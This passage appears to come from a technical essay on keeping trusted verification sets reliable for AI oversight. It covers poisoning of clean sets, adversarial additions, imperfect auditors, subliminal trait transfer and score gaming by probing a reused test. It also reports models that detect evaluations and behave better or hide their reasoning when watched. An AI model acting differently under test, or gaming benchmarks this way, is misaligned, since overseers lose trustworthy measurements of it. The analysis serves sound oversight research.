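| Best split for the overall rate | 70 | 0.57 points | 4.8 points |
| Half from each language | 200 | 0.68 points | 2.8 points |

Splitting the checks evenly between groups measures the overall harm rate as well as random sampling does, and the Portuguese rate three times as precisely. The best split for the overall rate makes the number of checks in each group, k_g, proportional to W_g·s_g, where W_g is the group's share of the data and s_g is the standard deviation of its harm labels. Because s_g depends on the group's harm rate, the overseer needs a rough idea of the harm rates beforehand.

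Stratification depends on accurate shares. If Portuguese requests grow to 10% and the overseer still uses 5%, the estimate stays at 1.95% while the true rate is 2.9%. A new random sample would pick up the change and would also include, in proportion, groups nobody had thought to list. An overseer who stratifies should therefore keep part of the budget for purely random draws.

### How much bias a small trusted set can have

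*FLTrust* (2020) measured the effect of making a small trusted set progressively less representative. In its federated learning method, the central machine holds 100 clean examples and computes its own gradient from them in every round. It weights each participant's gradient by the cosine of its angle to the clean gradient, or by zero if the cosine is negative. It then rescales all the gradients to the length of the clean one and takes the weighted average.

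In most of the tests, 20% of the participants were hostile. In tests on one version of the MNIST digits, where participants held different mixes of digits, the trusted set ranged from 50 to 500 images. A hundred images were enough, and larger sets reduced the error only slightly. Training on the 100 images alone gave an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% when the participants' gradients were added.

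A second experiment kept the trusted set at 100 images but drew more and more of them from a single class. The table gives error rates on the digits and on CIFAR-10, with no attack and with an attack designed for this method.

| Share of trusted images from one class | Digits, no attack | Digits, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (representative) | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
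| 20% | 5% | 7% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With ten classes, an error rate of 90% is no better than guessing. The method works well when one class has four times its proper share and fails somewhere between six and eight times. The attacked models fail at a smaller imbalance, because distorting the clean gradient makes it easier for a hostile gradient to pass as similar to it.

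A sufficiently biased trusted set is worse than none. On CIFAR-10 with no attack, a plain average of all participants' gradients had an error rate of 16%. The trusted-set method had an error rate of 90% when 80% of its trusted images came from one class, because it gave honest participants the wrong weights.

However, the experiment changes both the class balance and the number of images in the other classes. When 80 of the 100 images come from one class, only about two are left for each of the others. A set of 1,000 images with the same bias would have about 22 for each and might work much better, but the tests didn't include one.

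The evidence for the method is experimental. *FLTrust* also states a theorem for strongly convex losses, but the theorem can't hold for every learning rate. If the learning rate is zero, the model never changes, yet the bound still implies that it approaches the best model.

### Correct labels on badly chosen items

An adversary who influences which items enter a trusted set can spoil it even if every label is correct. Suppose experts check 300 random answers and find 30 harmful ones, a rate of 10%. If an adversary gets another 300 easy answers into the sample, all harmless and correctly labelled, the measured rate drops to 5%.

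The harm to a learner can be larger. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, study a model with these steps:

1. Chance draws m items from the distribution of interest.
2. An adversary who knows the true labels looks at the m items and adds as many others as it likes.
3. Every item, including the added ones, gets its correct label.
4. The learner receives all the items in random order and must predict the label of a new random item.

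The added items can increase error, even though they look like useful extra data. Larsen and colleagues prove that m of them can raise the expected error of one theoretically near-optimal method, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, to at least 25%. Without them, its expected error in the same example is at most 1/(m + 1), or 0.1% for m = 1,000.

The algorithm lists every way the allowed classifiers could label the training items and the new item together. It links two labellings if they differ on exactly one item, and for each link it marks one of the two as preferred. It makes these choices so that no labelling is passed over more often than necessary. When the training labels are consistent with both answers for the new item, the algorithm gives the answer from the preferred labelling.

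Suppose none of 2,000 patients has a certain disease, and each allowed classifier marks either nobody or exactly one patient as having it. In a random sample of 1,000 records, about 600 patients appear exactly once. The labelling "nobody" then has about 600 links, one for each classifier that marks one of those patients. The algorithm decides at most one of these links against "nobody", so it almost always predicts correctly that the next patient is healthy.

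The adversary adds a second record for every patient in the sample. Any classifier that flags a sampled patient must also flag that patient's second record, so its labelling differs from "nobody" in at least two places and the link between them disappears. Only the link for the new patient remains, and the algorithm has no basis for choosing either side of it. It therefore guesses, and is wrong half the time on patients outside the sample. About 61% of new draws are such patients, so the error is about 30%.

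Few people train models with this algorithm, and more ordinary methods are much less fragile. A method that picks any allowed classifier that fits all the training labels keeps its usual guarantee however many items the adversary adds, because a classifier that fits every item also fits the m random ones. That guarantee bounds the error at the order of V·ln(m/V)/m, where V is the VC dimension. The best methods for random data reach V/m, and many of them take a majority vote among classifiers trained on different parts of the data. If each part is a third of the data, about six added items can be enough to make such a method lose its advantage of a factor of ln(m/V), which is about 7 for V = 10 and m = 10,000. It is an open question whether any method can reach V/m against this adversary.

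The graph algorithm also keeps its full guarantee if the adversary must choose its items without seeing the random ones. An overseer who accepts outside contributions to a verified set should therefore collect them before drawing the random part, or at least before showing it to anyone.

Correct examples can be too narrow even when no adversary is involved. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training older versions of Anthropic's model Claude directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. After such training, the test cases no longer represent the situations the overseer cares about, although their labels are all still correct.

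### A purity audit with an imperfect checker

By the rule of three, 300 random items with none found bad limit the bad share of a dataset to 1%, but only if the checker notices every bad item. If the checker catches only a share c of the bad items, an item gets flagged with probability c times the bad share, so the bound becomes

bad share ≤ 3/(k·c).

| Share of bad items the checker catches | Possible bad share after 300 items and no flags | Inspections needed to get below 1% |
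|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 300 |
| 50% | 2% | 600 |
| 14% | 7% | 2,100 |
| 0% | 100% | No number is enough |

A second checker helps only by catching bad items that the first one misses. If two people each catch half of the bad items independently, they catch 75% together, which lowers the bound after 300 items from 2% to 1.3%. If both miss the same half, the bound stays at 2%.

The figure of 14% is roughly what Zeng and colleagues' annotators achieved on altered pictures. Because they also flagged 9% of the clean images, a perfectly clean set of 300 would have produced about 27 flags. To estimate the bad share, the overseer has to subtract the false flags:

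bad share = (flagged share − 0.09)/(0.14 − 0.09).

Dividing by 0.05 multiplies every error by 20. With 300 images, the flagged share has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the estimate of the bad share has a standard error of about 33 points, too large for the audit to provide much information about it. To reduce that 33-point error to one point, the annotators would have to inspect about 330,000 images.

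The overseer can measure c, the share of bad items the checker catches, by mixing known bad items into the pile. If the checker catches 30 out of 60, c is probably between 37% and 63%. If c is 37% and the checker flags none of 300 items, the bad share is at most about 2.7%. The planted items must be as hard to spot as the real bad items, because a catch rate measured on crude forgeries may not hold for subtler ones.

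### Data that look harmless and pass on a trait

For some data c may be zero, because nothing is wrong with any single item. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, trained one language model on lists containing only numbers, written by another model that preferred owls. The trained model came to prefer owls too. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. The transfer through paraphrases described in the first section is a later example.

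A short calculation suggests why the content matters so little. Suppose a small change Δ would turn a student model's parameters into its teacher's. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix describing how the outputs respond to each parameter. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that step with Δ is a positive multiple of |JΔ|², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore can't move the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind. If the two models don't share a starting point, Δ isn't small and the argument no longer applies.

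This kind of contamination matters mainly when the overseer trains a model on the trusted set, as some repair methods do. If the overseer only compares a model's answers with verified labels, no trait can pass to the model.

Reading the data more carefully won't help here, so the overseer has to rely on knowing where the data came from. A trusted set for training should not contain text written by the suspect model or a close relative. *FLTrust* gives similar advice for a different reason. It acknowledges that its method may fail if the clean examples are poisoned, either by an insider or because they came from the internet, and recommends that a company have its own employees produce them. Google did this for its keyboard app by having employees type on it. But a technology company's employees may not type like other people, so their data may be less representative even though it is easier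 to keep clean.

### An adversary who knows the trusted set

As the first section explained, an adversary who knows the trusted points can cancel the benefit of the untrusted set by reflecting half of the good data across the trusted average. In high dimensions, this attack can leave the overseer with a large error. With 50 trusted points in 10,000 dimensions and a standard deviation of σ in each dimension, the trusted average is typically about 14σ from the true mean. The reflected cluster is then about 28σ from the real one, with the trusted average halfway between them. An overseer who can't tell the clusters apart has an error of about 14σ. If the adversary had not known the trusted set, the error of Zhao and Wan's method would have been of the order of σ/√α, or about 1.4σ for α = 0.5, ignoring constants.

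One more trusted point is enough to undo the damage if the overseer draws it after the adversary has acted. Along the line between the two clusters, a good point has a standard deviation of at most σ around the true mean, and the halfway mark is 14σ away. By Chebyshev's inequality, the new point falls on the wrong side of that mark at most 0.5% of the time. The attack also works only if the good data look the same after reflection. An overseer that knows the good data are skewed to one side can identify the false cluster by its skew to the other.

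Zhao and Wan consider it practical to require that the trusted set stay secret, because an overseer can usually collect a small set from a reliable source that the attacker has not inspected. This is plausible if the overseer uses the set once. But when the set guides many rounds of training, it affects what the participants receive in each round, and this gradually reveals the set.

The tests in *FLTrust* give some idea of how much a leak of the trusted set would help an attacker. *FLTrust* assumed that the adaptive attacker knew how closely each participant's gradient matched the clean one. With 20% of participants hostile, this attack did little damage as long as the trusted set was representative. On the digits, the method withstood standard attacks with up to 90% of participants hostile. Against the adaptive attack, it kept its accuracy on the six datasets until roughly 40% to 60% of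 participants were hostile. Knowledge of the trusted set therefore seems to have helped the attacker, though *FLTrust* did not test the same attack without that knowledge.

### Tests that an overseer uses more than once

Reusing a test set leaks information even if nobody ever sees the items. Suppose 100 models all have a true error rate of 10%, and an overseer tests each one on the same 300 verified questions and picks the one with the fewest errors. If the models' errors are independent, the chosen model's measured error rate will be about 5.7% by luck alone, but its error rate on new questions will still be 10%.

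Someone who wants a high score can do this deliberately. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, an attacker can submit 100 sets of answers chosen by flipping coins and get the score of each set from the overseer. The attacker then keeps the sets that scored above 50%, reverses the answers in those that scored below, and submits the majority answer to each question. This final submission scores about 60%, although the attacker has not read the questions and has learned nothing that would help with new ones. With 1,000 sets of coin flips, the score rises to about 79%.

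A large test set offers some protection, because the best of 100 sets of coin flips scores only about 53% on 10,000 questions. Reporting fewer scores, or keeping a second verified set for a single final check, usually takes less verification than enlarging the test set. An overseer with 600 verified questions may do better to split them into two sets of 300 than to use them as one set.

Published tests leak more directly. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) concerns a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Some answers had appeared online in academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model could find them by searching. In some cases, the model also recognised the benchmark and decrypted the answers. Encrypting a published test is therefore not enough to keep it secret from a capable model with web access.

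### Models that suspect a test

If a model can recognise that items belong to a trusted set, it may behave differently on them than it does elsewhere, even if it doesn't know the particular items. If it does behave differently, the set is no longer representative.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. According to the same report, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning once they were told about a monitor.

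In the worst case, a model that suspects it is being tested behaves well only for that reason. Suppose such a model passes 300 tests without a failure, which would normally limit its failure rate to 1%, but in 96% of them it considers that it might be in a test. Only the remaining 12 tests are then evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use, and they limit the failure rate only to 22%. A test set ten times larger would lower that limit to about 2.5%.

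The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may behave the same way regardless. How often models act on this suspicion is harder to measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post by cheema (2026), discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators used tools that read a model's internal states. They judged that in 43% of the audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

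One such estimate comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the blogger peralice (2026). The experiment put models in an environment built to tempt them into taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an extra sentence at the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For Fable 5.2, an obvious test would therefore have understated the problem by a factor of about five. The extra sentence had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

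In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests with how they respond in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring.

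Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated did not significantly change the success rate. Naming the test's true objective shifted the rate substantially in one direction, and naming a false objective shifted it in the other. This may help reconcile their result with the shortcut experiment, where the extra sentence mentioned agent behaviour and so hinted at the objective. If so, a model's belief about what a test measures matters more than whether it suspects a test.

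The overseer can't assume that the bias is always in the safe direction, and more tests of the same kind won't average it out. The overseer can measure it by also verifying some cases from real use and comparing their failure rate with the rate on the tests. If both rates are around 10%, estimating the gap to within five percentage points takes about 280 verified cases from each setting. Cases from real use also can't carry the signs of an artificial test, but they stay useful only if the overseer doesn't publish them.
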